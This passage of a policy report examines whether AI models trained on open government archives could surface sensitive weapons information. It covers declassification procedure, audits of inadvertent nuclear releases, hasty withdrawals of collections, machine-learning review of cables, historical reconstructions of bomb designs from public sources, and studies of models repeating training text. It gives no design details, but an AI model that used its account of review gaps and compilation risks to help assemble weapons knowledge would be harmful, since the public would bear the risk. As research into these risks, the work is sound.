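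The proposed solution is to regulate what users see. An agency would get a safe harbour from the database rules if it tested a model thoroughly, filtered its outputs and showed that the model does not reproduce personal information. This is reasonable for names and addresses, because software can recognise their form. It works badly for compilation, because a filter cannot look for an association that nobody has written down.

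Classification by compilation, under Section 1.7(e), concerns associations between items that no single item reveals. Training finds patterns across documents, so Feldman's central point, that models learn patterns instead of storing records, is closer to a description of this risk than a reassurance about it. The point is reassuring when the worry is that a model will repeat somebody's file.

The 2024 guidance does not address that problem because it is about personal information. The intelligence director's office committed to revisiting the guidance every six months but had not published a revision when Feldman wrote.

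## How are government records cleared for release, and what has been missed?

Many of the older reports in open archives were once classified. They became public because a reviewer cleared them, or because a deadline passed and no agency objected. Anything released by mistake becomes part of the training data for a model trained on the full archive. The record of errors in declassification review is therefore the closest thing to an estimate of how much sensitive material an open corpus would contain.

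### From secret to public in 25 years

An official who classifies a document under Executive Order 13526 must set a date or event for ending its secrecy. The text published by the Information Security Oversight Office makes ten years the default and 25 the normal limit, with exceptions for human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The same official can declassify the document later, as can a successor, a supervisor, or anyone delegated the power in writing. For old records, a delegated reviewer usually makes the decision using a guide that lists what is still secret, at what level and for how long.

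Suppose the Army holds a classified report from May 1999 on metals for engines, and archivists have judged it worth keeping permanently. The order declassifies it automatically on 31 December 2024, whether or not anyone has read it. Before that date:

1. An Army reviewer compares the report with the Army's guide and looks for anything that fits one of nine exemptions. One of them covers information that would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. Others cover human sources, codes, current war plans and weak points in infrastructure.
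2. If some of the information came from another agency, the reviewer flags it, and the National Declassification Center, part of the National Archives, refers it to that agency. The agency has a year to decide. If it doesn't answer, its information becomes public.
3. If the reviewer suspects that the report contains nuclear weapons information, the deadline stops applying until someone with nuclear training, or the Energy Department itself, has settled the matter.
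4. The Army withholds whatever is exempt, and the rest becomes public.

Before the first step, an agency must get its exemptions approved by an interagency appeals panel and describe the damage that releasing each kind of information would do. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026) sets out what each agency may currently withhold. The Energy Department may use six of the nine exemptions at 25 years, three at 50, and none at 75. By 50 years, the order itself protects only human sources and key weapon design concepts, and an agency that wants to withhold more has to make an extraordinary case.

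According to the notice, 11 of the 31 approved agency guides date from 2018, including the Energy Department's. The people who wrote them presumably had in mind a foreign analyst or a terrorist reading a released page, and are unlikely to have considered an AI model trained on all the released pages together.

This procedure favors release because an agency that does nothing usually loses the right to keep a record secret. Anyone can also ask for a review of a particular document and appeal a refusal to the panel.

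### Restricted Data has no deadline

Under the federal regulation on nuclear weapons information, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), Restricted Data is never declassified automatically, even when it shares a page with information that is. An authorised person has to declassify it.

The Energy Department clears records for release in two steps. An official first decides whether a piece of information can be public, whatever document it appears in. The criteria include how widely known the information already is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group get a weapon, and how much the public would gain from its release. Trained reviewers then go through individual documents and remove anything that is still secret. The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years.

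A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name. It mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as how many there were and where the services kept them. The Energy and Defense Departments have to agree before releasing it.

The regulation lists subjects that are presumed secret, such as detailed weapon designs, and subjects that are presumed open, such as basic materials science and biology. The open list includes the mere fact that any material is present at a named Energy Department site. In the hypothetical case of the three documents, the accident summary that mentions the alloy might well be cleared on that ground alone. The regulation has its own compilation rule, but that too works only if a reviewer notices the connection between documents.

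The regulation also states that the open literature may contain information that is still classified, so a document's presence in a library does not prove that anyone cleared it. People with access to Restricted Data are forbidden to confirm whether a published item is classified or accurate. Confirmation could do further damage, but the rule also means that a developer who finds a suspicious passage in a public report while assembling a training corpus cannot simply ask a cleared scientist about it.

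### The Energy Department's audits

The 25-year rule began with a 1995 executive order. Agencies then had hundreds of millions of old pages to process, and many of their reviewers could not recognise nuclear weapons information. Congress responded in 1998 and 1999 with amendments named after Senators Jon Kyl and Trent Lott. A specially trained reviewer now had to read each series of files page by page, unless the agency could certify that the series was highly unlikely to contain such information. The Energy Department also had to report to Congress on the nuclear weapons information that had already been released.

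The Department of Energy's *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) describes an audit of 948,000 pages. The affected documents totaled about 14,890 pages, though many of those pages would have been harmless. In a covering letter, the Secretary of Energy added that auditors had caught roughly 2,250 more documents before their public release. The department had raised the number of reviewers at the National Archives from 15 to 44.

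More than twenty further reports followed. The table gives the results of five, including the Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) and one that Aftergood describes in *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* (2006).

| Report | Pages examined | Pages with Restricted or Formerly Restricted Data | Per million pages | Source |
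|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | about 100 million | 840 | 8 | Department of Energy |
| Nineteenth, released January 2006 | over 150,000 | 115 | about 770 | Aftergood |
| Microfilm, 2006 | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3.5 | Department of Energy |
| Twenty-second, August 2006 | 465,760 | 736 | 1,580 | Department of Energy |
| Twenty-fifth, May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 296 | Department of Energy |

According to *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006), the Department of Energy's audits had covered 204 million pages by August 2006 and found 2,766 documents with a problem. The department had withdrawn 6,640 pages, about one in every 31,000 covered. The audits cost nearly $22 million, or about 11 cents per page covered and $3,300 per page withdrawn.

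The true error rate is probably higher than one in 31,000, because nobody read most of those pages. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2001 that contractors had "sampled" about 200 million pages, looked more closely at 107 million, and set aside about 30 million to read page by page (figures reproduced in *Results of DoE reviews at NARA*, 2001). If all 6,640 pages had come from those 30 million, the rate among pages that somebody read would be about one in 4,500. The true rate depends on what was in the boxes that the contractors only sampled.

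The rates in the table also differ by a factor of about 450, as one would expect if the errors are concentrated in a few collections. A single average is then a poor guide to the next archive. Boxes of consular correspondence may contain nothing sensitive, while a 1960 file on military planning could have something sensitive on every tenth page. In the 2007 audit, 307 of the 515 affected documents had wrong or missing markings, and none of them was the Energy Department's own. Reviewers at other agencies had been handling nuclear information that nobody had labelled as such. A digitisation project that copies old labels into a new database could have the same problem.

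The counts probably overstate the harm, however. Most of the withdrawn pages contained Formerly Restricted Data, and Aftergood noted that the most common finding was the location of an old weapons depot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) suggested that nine pages in 2.6 million might be well within what a risk-management policy can reasonably achieve. That view is sensible for microfilm, because a spy would have had to find the right reel, but it is less reassuring for a corpus that a computer will process in full, where the number of sensitive pages matters more than the percentage.

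The auditors searched only for nuclear information in files at the National Archives. They did not check the technical reports on OSTI's public site, and there is no comparable public audit for biological or chemical research. The auditors also would not have recorded a page that was sensitive only in combination with another.

### Five withdrawals

The audits removed pages in small numbers. On other occasions, governments have taken down whole collections, generally in a hurry.

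The first case followed the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. In January 2002 *The New York Times* reported that US agencies were still selling old government reports on germ weapons to the public. Officials began to withdraw more than 6,600 technical documents, most of them on the production of biological and chemical weapons. Agencies had been selling the reports for years and had no way to recover the copies already sold. There seems to be no good public account of how many of the withdrawn documents the agencies later released again.

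In October 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials, closed its online library after press reports that the library held sensitive details of sites with radioactive material. The commission restored the library's hundreds of thousands of documents in stages as staff screened them. Under a separate policy that year, it had also sealed all documents about two companies that make nuclear fuel for the Navy, including some 1,740 that had been public. Anyone who had downloaded documents before the closures still had them. The policy kept a 2006 spill of highly enriched uranium at a Tennessee plant secret for more than a year. The commission dropped the policy in 2007, after members of Congress complained.

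The captured Iraqi documents are the clearest case of release without review. After the 2003 invasion, the US government held some 48,000 boxes of Iraqi records, far more than its translators could read. Members of Congress wanted the public to help search them for evidence of Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes, so the government began posting them online in March 2006. About a dozen of the posted documents concerned Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War, and officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency objected privately. The government shut the whole site in November, when *The New York Times* asked about those documents, but readers had been able to copy records from the site for nearly eight months. The site did not reopen, although a research centre in Washington later gave scholars access to a selection of the records.

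In March 2013 NASA took its technical reports server offline. Frank Wolf, who chaired the congressional committee overseeing NASA's budget, had raised the case of a Chinese researcher at a NASA centre and demanded that the agency remove its public technical databases until staff had checked them for export-controlled information. The server came back within about two months, with many reports still missing. The researcher pleaded guilty to misusing a NASA laptop, but prosecutors said they had found no sensitive information on it. Libraries had kept many of the reports on paper and microfiche.

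In December 2018, historians at the UK National Archives found that they could no longer order files on the country's nuclear programme, because the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority and the Ministry of Defence wanted a security review. The withdrawal covered large parts of two record series, one on civil atomic energy and one on the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. Some of the files had been open for decades. Some returned after the review, while others stayed closed for much longer. The archive lets readers photograph documents, so historians have their own copies of files they had used.

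Journalists, a politician or a foreign agency, rather than routine checks, prompted most of these withdrawals. Much of the material had never been classified, so declassification review would not have caught it. Three times, officials closed an entire library or website because they could not quickly tell which items were dangerous. Withdrawing material does not change a model already trained on it.

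### The cost of hiding harmless material

Historians have complained for years that the government withdraws far more than secrets. To secure the nine pages found in 2006, the Energy Department withdrew seven reels of microfilm that also held 2,100 harmless pages, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack*. The 515 documents in the 2007 audit ran to 9,191 pages, and only 1,193 of them contained nuclear information.

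Reviewers have sometimes withheld information that was already public. *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006) showed that Pentagon reviewers were blacking out the numbers of missiles the United States had during the Cold War: 1,000 Minuteman, 54 Titan II and 656 submarine-launched missiles. Four Secretaries of Defense had published such figures at the time. One of the censored charts came from a 1971 public report to Congress, and Burr could use the Pentagon's annual reports to fill in several of the blanks in another document. The Defense Department restored the 1971 charts on appeal in September 2006.

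Burr also compared different releases of the same document. A 1964 memorandum by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was released in 1999 and again in 2006, and the two reviewers often cut different passages. The 1999 release of talking points that Henry Kissinger prepared for President Ford included missile numbers that were cut from the 2006 release. In each case, at least one reviewer was wrong, or the standard had changed even though the facts had not.

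Burr accepts that it made sense to retrieve weapon design information, but objects that reviewers with poor guidelines spent much of their effort on depots and missile counts. This is partly a security argument, since reviewers who are censoring published numbers have less time to look for designs. The practice has not ended. *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, published by Reader Supported News, describes the removal of records about a 1983 war scare from a published volume of diplomatic history. Its author searched the minutes of the volume's advisory committee from 2022 to 2025 and found no mention of the change.

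### Machines that copy the reviewers

Agencies now have more electronic records than people can read, and some have turned to software to review them. In October 2022 the State Department began a three-month trial on diplomatic cables, the formal messages between embassies and Washington. Staff trained a model to predict whether a human reviewer would declassify a cable or exempt it. The American Historical Association says they trained it on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested whether it could match the decisions on cables from 1997. The association adds that the algorithm does not understand the information it sorts.

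The State Department's model for reviewing cables matched human reviewers' decisions 97% of the time, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*. The trial cost about $400,000 and cut staff time by around 60%. By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, and the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that it reduced human reading by 80%. People still read the cables that the model can't classify confidently, check its work, and watch for topics missing from its training examples.

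An official later gave the level of agreement as 97 to 99%, which prompted the National Security Archive's *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023). The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many cables the human reviewers released. If they released 97 in every 100, a program that released everything would match their decisions 97% of the time and catch no secrets. A 3% disagreement rate across 450,000 cables would be 13,500 cables. People will have read some of those because the model flagged them as uncertain, but it matters a good deal whether the others were harmless cables withheld or sensitive ones released.

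Cables are also among the easiest records to start with, since they are typed, uniform and already in a database. The State Department's Eric Stein told Federal News Network (2024) that the technology works less well on PDFs, photographs and video. Handwritten notes and photographs make up a good part of the historic nuclear archive.

Outside researchers cannot test the State Department's model, but they can test similar ones on leaked cables. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) took 16,000 cables that WikiLeaks had published and trained six models to separate the restricted from the unrestricted. BERT, a language model from 2018, did best, with 89.14% accuracy. It caught 86.66% of the sensitive cables. At that rate, it would miss about 1,100 of the 8,387 sensitive cables in the collection.

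Many cables carry traces of their classification in the text, such as a letter in brackets at the start of each paragraph. A simple classifier that counts words scored 99% on the raw cables, but only 86% after Zainab and colleagues removed these markings, which shows that it had relied on them. That shortcut would fail on documents with missing or incorrect markings, which made up more than half of the Energy Department's 2007 findings.

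A second system, described in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026), does better. BERT had read only the opening of each cable, and sensitive cables tend to be long. The new system combines two language models and also reads the end of each cable. The core version reached 90.72% accuracy, and the full version caught 93.54% of sensitive cables but missed around 540. The paper also cites earlier work on government records that scored only 0.70 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that leaked cables are a fairly easy test. Today's large models are far more capable than BERT and might do much better, particularly on technical material.

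A stronger model would still have to learn from past human decisions. The WikiLeaks benchmark treats the marking an official put on each cable the day it was written as the correct answer. That marking shows how cautious the official was, which may have little to do with whether releasing the cable decades later would do harm. The benchmark's sensitive and non-sensitive groups also overlap in substance, since cables marked "Limited Official Use" count as sensitive while those marked "For Official Use Only" do not.

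The State Department's examples are better in that they record actual release decisions. But two people reviewing the McNamara memorandum made different cuts, and human reviewers had released all 2,766 documents that the Energy Department later found. A model trained to imitate such reviewers would learn to release similar documents, and its developers would count each of those releases as correct. The State Department lists more consistent decisions among the benefits, and it is probably right, but a model can also make the same mistakes consistently. A better test would have nuclear specialists review a random sample of cables without seeing either the model's decision or the original reviewer's.

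### The order to check data for weapons risk

None of these reviews considers what a model could learn from a dataset, though federal policy did for about fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covered any large model that could substantially help non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even if its developer had added safeguards.

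Section 4.7 of the order dealt with the data that might go into one. It recognised the mosaic effect and set up a two-stage review. First, the Chief Data Officer Council, made up of the officials in charge of each agency's data, had 270 days to write guidelines for security reviews. It had to consult the Defense, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The guidelines were to cover data that could help someone develop those weapons or autonomous tools for cyberattacks. Agencies then had 180 days to review every dataset in their inventories and deal with the most serious weapons risks, including the use of the data to train AI. The section also required the council to preserve public access to government data.

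The guidelines were due by 26 July 2024. The White House announced that day that agencies had completed every action due within 270 days, which would include the guidelines. If the council finished them that day, the agencies' own reviews were due by 22 January 2025. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January. Some agencies may have finished their reviews by then, but no public tally shows how many datasets they examined or whether they withheld any.

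An order issued three days later directed officials to review actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. Nothing of the same scope has replaced section 4.7. The open-data rules still require agencies to consider combined information, but they do not mention weapons or model training. When the Genesis Mission began ten months after the revocation, no government-wide rule specifically required agencies to consider, before releasing a dataset, what a model might learn from it about weapons.

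## What did people piece together from open records before AI?

Several people worked out parts of nuclear weapon design from public sources long before language models existed. Most of them did it to make a political argument, either that secrecy was futile or that governments should guard plutonium and enriched uranium more closely because nobody could keep the designs secret. The most careful attempt, though, was an experiment that a US weapons laboratory ran on its own initiative.

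### Nine scientists in Philadelphia

In autumn 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania gave a series of seminars on how the atomic bomb worked. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, all nine had worked on radar during the war and had no connection with the Manhattan Project. By design, none of them was an expert on the topics. They used the pre-war physics literature and an official history the government published three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

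They turned their notes into a book and, after some argument with the publisher, sent it to the War Department. One chapter ended with a correct idea about bomb design that the government kept classified until 1951. An official accused the writers of having seen secret reports. They answered that one suspicious figure came from the physicist Niels Bohr, quoted in *The New York Times*, and that a suspicious word was in the dictionary.

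Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, advised the War Department not to comment on the manuscript, because a request for precise cuts would show the authors what they had got right. The department insisted on cutting the section anyway, and the book came out in 1948 and drew almost no notice. But 30 or 40 copies of the early version had already gone out, and the publisher had apparently lost the list of recipients.

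William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb, suspected that the authors had received help. He thought bright young physicists could try out guesses in conversation with Los Alamos veterans and learn which were correct. Wellerstein does not report whether anyone established that this had happened. If it had, the book would be weaker evidence of what open records reveal. The later experiment included precautions against such help.

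### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s four countries had nuclear weapons, and American analysts called the possibility that more would get them the "Nth country problem". From May 1964 to April 1967 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how hard it would be for another country to develop them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do so using only unclassified technology.

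The National Security Archive (2025) gives the most detailed public account and has published what the government has released. Livermore began the experiment with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a permanent job at the laboratory. It was supposed to last a year, but Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work.

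The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would reveal something. They held security clearances even though they had to avoid classified material, because the born-secret rule would cover any weapon design they produced.

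In April 1967 the design underwent a "hypothetical test", without being built. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing the CIA, the State Department and other weapons laboratories without knowing whether experts thought it would work. After their last briefing, at Livermore, the veteran weapon designer James Frank told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson recalled that the explosion would have been on the same order as Hiroshima.

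Livermore's weapon designers were as well qualified to judge as anyone, but their reasoning is still secret. Frank said at one briefing that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. The government has since released some of the background, such as the rules, the costs and the general approach, but it still withholds most of the design, the main conclusions, the technical appendices, the chronology and the bibliography. It has also removed the participants' notes on possible security leaks they had noticed at the laboratory and in print.

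Withholding the bibliography is surprising because the experimenters worked from open sources. The likely reason, as with classification by compilation, is that the list would show a reader which few publications in a technical library matter. The National Security Archive accepts that design information deserves special protection, but it has appealed some of the cuts because the department may have released the same information before.

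Because of these redactions, outsiders cannot tell how much of the design came from documents and how much the three physicists worked out for themselves. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three could have done it, Frank suggested not. All three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the Manhattan Project had not, and they could draw on twenty years of later publications.

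Three years is also an unreliable estimate of the time required. The group chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and thought they could have finished the other much sooner. Two Livermore critics remarked that a government in a hurry might not have made the same choice.

### A student and a truck driver

In 1976, the Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips wrote a paper on designing a crude atomic bomb from public information. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised it on the understanding that he would supply nothing classified. Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation. Lange recalls in *Rally 'Round the Cannon* that Phillips had to guess at one part of the design and that people at Princeton argued for months about whether the bomb would work.

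Dyson thought the question had no meaning because the sketch was far too rough to answer it. He wrote in a memoir that Phillips had mastered some difficult physics, but that the frightening part of the paper was its account of how quickly a twenty-year-old had collected the information. Phillips got some of it by telephoning companies under false pretences rather than from documents. In early 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, and Phillips went to the FBI. The paper is good evidence of how easy it was to gather the material, but almost no evidence of whether the design was correct.

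Phillips and the other students who tried this in the 1970s agreed to censor themselves, as the Pennsylvania scientists had, but Howard Morland, who wrote the *Progressive* article, did not.

John Coster-Mullen, a truck driver with no degree, spent nearly thirty years reconstructing the two atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan. In 1993 he began writing a brochure to go with scale models he planned to sell. By 2017 it had grown into a 431-page book, according to *North Korea Designed A Nuke. So Did This Truck Driver* (2017), an NPR article that Michigan Public republished. He studied declassified photographs and papers, but he also measured museum pieces and put a small camera inside a bomb casing on display. At one lecture the speaker showed a commemorative paperweight that came from the same mould as a secret component, and Coster-Mullen measured it afterwards.

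Coster-Mullen's best-known claim was that almost every published description of the Hiroshima bomb had a central feature wrong. In the obituary *In Memoriam*, Wellerstein (2021) admits to having first treated this as one more speculation. Several years later, Wellerstein found an archival document on a minor manufacturing matter that made sense only if Coster-Mullen was right. The document did not state the claim, but it settled the question for Wellerstein, who already had the claim in mind.

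The work has had little other public checking. Former weapon designers whom the NPR reporter contacted would not comment on it, although Wellerstein called it the "gold standard". The origin of the central idea is also in some doubt. Coster-Mullen, the most famous of the amateurs, told the reporter that nobody had leaked anything to him, but Wellerstein writes that Harlow Russ, who had worked on the wartime bombs, gave him the main idea. If Wellerstein is right, Coster-Mullen's most famous finding began with a tip, which he then confirmed from documents.

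For decades, then, nearly every published source repeated the same false claim. A language model trained on those sources at the time would presumably have learned it too. Wide reading helps only if the reader gives enough weight to the one document that contradicts the others.

### New measurements from old films

These people were trying to recover what someone in the government already knew. Old records can also contain information that nobody has extracted. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States carried out 210 atmospheric nuclear tests and made about 10,000 films of them with high-speed cameras. The films then slowly decomposed in vaults around the country.

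Greg Spriggs, a weapon physicist at Livermore, led a small team that set out to scan and reanalyse the nuclear test films. According to *Physicist declassifies rescued nuclear test films* (2017), the team had by then found around 6,500 films, scanned about 4,200 and reanalysed 400 to 500. Spriggs discovered that much of the published data was wrong, with some values off by 20 or perhaps 30 per cent.

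The errors came from how people had read the films. In the 1950s, analysts projected each frame onto a grid and judged by eye where the edge of the fireball was. WBGO's *Digitization Unearths New Data From Cold War-Era Nuclear Test Films* (2017) explains that this gave inconsistent estimates of a bomb's yield (the energy it released), and that the edge is much clearer in the scans. For a two-second film, software also cut the time needed to work out the camera's true speed from eight hours to about five minutes. Spriggs had a handful of people, compared with the roughly 1,000 analysts once employed by the company that shot the films.

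The work produced better measurements, and Spriggs said the team had also found things about the explosions that nobody had seen before. He said specialists in nuclear forensics were already using some of the new correlations.

To analyse a film, Spriggs also needed the data sheet that recorded where its camera had stood and how it was set up, and the team included an expert in finding lost paperwork. The Energy Department proposed linking records across its historic nuclear archive, and the rescanning is a small working example of the benefits. It also shows a difficulty for declassification review, because a reviewer can judge what present methods extract from a film or a table of measurements, but better methods may later extract more from the same record.

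New analysis of old material can mislead as well. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the official yield of Trinity, the first nuclear test, was 18.6 kilotons in 1945, and the government raised it to 21 in 1963. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021), scientists measured thirteen pieces of glassy residue from the site with modern instruments and got 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2. But *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* reports yields from 5.8 to 14.9 kilotons, based on a simpler method applied to four pieces. At least one of these analyses must be far off, even though both teams measured physical samples.

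### What the records leave out

Each case so far produced a document or a number. Many scholars of weapons programmes think the harder part is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and that documents do not convey well. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use historical records and designers' recollections to argue that such skill is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They conclude that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. People who wanted them back would partly have to reinvent them, even if they had the old papers.

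MacKenzie and Spinardi use the Manhattan Project as one of their examples. In a summary for The Independent, they recall that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Frank made much the same point when he introduced the Nth Country briefings. He said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer.

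The most cited American example is Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, closed the plant, and needed more of it when refurbishing of the warheads began. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the NNSA lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make the material. The agency spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.

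This case does not show how much of the trouble came from missing skill and how much from missing records, though people often describe it as a government that had the instructions and still could not follow them. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes the auditors' finding that the agency "had kept few records of the process", and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Management was another cause. The new plant opened about a year late, and the agency did not use its pilot plant to test the process as planned. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours arms reductions, thought poor planning had at least as much to do with the trouble as lost expertise.

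The NNSA said that any new production line for a complex material has such problems. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, the agency said it had solved them all and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Its engineers did recover the process, but with a large budget and help from specialists at several laboratories and private firms.

For biology, the fullest argument of this kind is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University. She compared the American and Soviet programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and concluded that money, materials and written information did not predict success. Living organisms are fragile and variable, so results depended on teams that had worked together for years under competent managers. Secrecy made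 this teamwork harder, because a covert programme splits its people into groups that cannot consult one another. Aum had money and university-trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed.

### Design, device and programme

The Livermore result and the Fogbank result can both be right, because a design, a working device and a weapons programme are different achievements. Dobson and Selden produced a design and never had to machine a part or train a workforce. According to the National Security Archive, their report put the cost of a plutonium production complex at roughly $60 million in the money of the time, plus about $10 million a year to run it with several hundred people. An archive can supply few of the things a country needs for a weapons programme. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis gives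 an incomplete list of these needs that includes nuclear material, several kinds of specialist, processing plants, a test site, and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

The nuclear case probably makes this argument look stronger than it is, because nuclear material is so hard to make. A biological programme needs far less industrial plant, so skill is a larger part of the barrier. If AI could provide that skill, the protection that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes would shrink.

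How much tacit knowledge an AI model could provide depends on why that knowledge is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some know-how is unwritten only because nobody bothered to record it, or because journals do not print failed attempts. Laboratory notebooks and decades of plant operating data may hold traces of it, and a model trained on them might put it into words for the first time. A capable model can also suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. But no model can give a novice manual skill through text, and a model may miss a habit that mattered if the original workers did not know it mattered. Trials that measure uplift, meaning how much better people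 do with AI than without it, test this more directly than the history of old programmes does.

### From human readers to machines

The historical cases show that skilled and determined people could piece together a lot from public sources, but they don't show how often such attempts succeeded. People who tried and failed had little reason to publish, and anyone who succeeded for a hostile government had a strong incentive to keep it secret. Most of the people who came forward wanted to prove that it could be done.

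The Livermore experiment also had no comparison group of equally good physicists attempting a design without a library, so it did not measure what the library contributed. Al Ameen's test with invented companies had the same problem, since readers often gave the right answer without support in the records. Models are easier to study in this respect because a physicist can't unlearn a report, but a developer can train one copy of a model with an archive and another without it, then ask both the same questions.

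The work in these cases mainly required time, which is the requirement a machine is most likely to remove. A computer can quickly read what Coster-Mullen read over decades. But his museum visits and conversations with veterans are not in any archive, and they seem to have mattered as much as the reading.

People using an AI model would still need to know whether its answer was right. Dobson and Selden believed in their design but needed Frank to confirm it, and Coster-Mullen's main claim looked like guesswork to an expert until a document turned up that supported it. Someone who asks a model about a weapon may get ten plausible answers and have no one like Frank to check them. This gives officials a good reason to keep following Bradbury's advice and decline to comment, although silence protects less in fields where a person can easily test an answer at home.

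## Can a model infer what no training document states?

Language models can infer facts that no training document states, but in experiments they have done so unreliably and only with simple facts. They do much better when they can read the relevant documents and write out their reasoning.

Sensitive information from an archive could reach a user in three ways. In the invented case of the alloy study, the furnace catalogue and the accident summary, they would look like this:

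- Memorisation: a model trained on the archive repeats a sentence or a number from the alloy study.
- Out-of-context reasoning: the same model works out what the building made, with none of the documents in its prompt.
- Reasoning over retrieved documents: a model searches the archive during a task, reads all three documents and draws the conclusion.

An investigator can match a memorised sentence to its source with a text search, and a retrieval system can log which documents it opened. Out-of-context reasoning leaves no matching sentence or log, so it is the hardest of the three to detect.

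### Repeating the training text

*LEAK IT* (Maricato, 2026) audited Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public corpus. Because the corpus is public, Maricato could choose 500 documents that were in the training data, 300 with an email address and 200 with a telephone number. Maricato gave each model the text just before the identifier and sampled 32 continuations. A document counted as leaked only if a continuation contained the exact identifier and the model did not also produce it after unrelated text. The second condition excludes addresses so common that the model would write them anywhere.

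The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, leaked 83 of the 500 identifiers, or 16.6%. The smallest, with 410 million, leaked 5.6%. Removing near-duplicate documents from the training corpus made no detectable difference. The largest model leaked 35.8% of the identifiers in code and configuration files but 12.1% of those in prose.

Longer passages were harder to recover. When Maricato tested a mid-sized Pythia model on arbitrary stretches of text, the model completed code from its training data much better than code it had not seen, but it showed no such gap on scientific preprints. Technical reports resemble preprints more than they resemble code, so a model of this size would probably not reproduce them at length, though it might still repeat a short string such as a part number.

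Some apparent leaks are guesses. If the text before an email address contains the owner's name and employer, a model can often construct the address without having seen it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each identifier the prompt already revealed, using data in 32 languages. The email addresses that their largest model reproduced overlapped with the prompt by 90% on average, compared with 50% for those it missed. Many of the telephone numbers it got right came after a nearly identical number, such as a fax number. Without such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

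Maricato's control does not rule out guessing, because swapping in unrelated text removes the clues as well as the context. So some of the 83 leaks are probably guesses. Telephone numbers are harder to guess than email addresses, but the largest Pythia model still leaked 9.5% of them. Luo and colleagues counted only the most likely continuation and found about 1% of email addresses, while Maricato allowed 32 attempts. Someone attacking a model can also make 32 attempts, but won't know which one is right.

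All of these models are small by current standards, and the leakage rate tripled from the smallest Pythia model to the largest, so the rate in larger models could exceed 16.6%.

### Five tests of out-of-context reasoning

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on inferring a hidden fact from many training documents, reported in *Connecting the Dots*. They wanted to know whether enough hints might remain for a model to work out a dangerous fact after a developer deletes every statement of it from a corpus.

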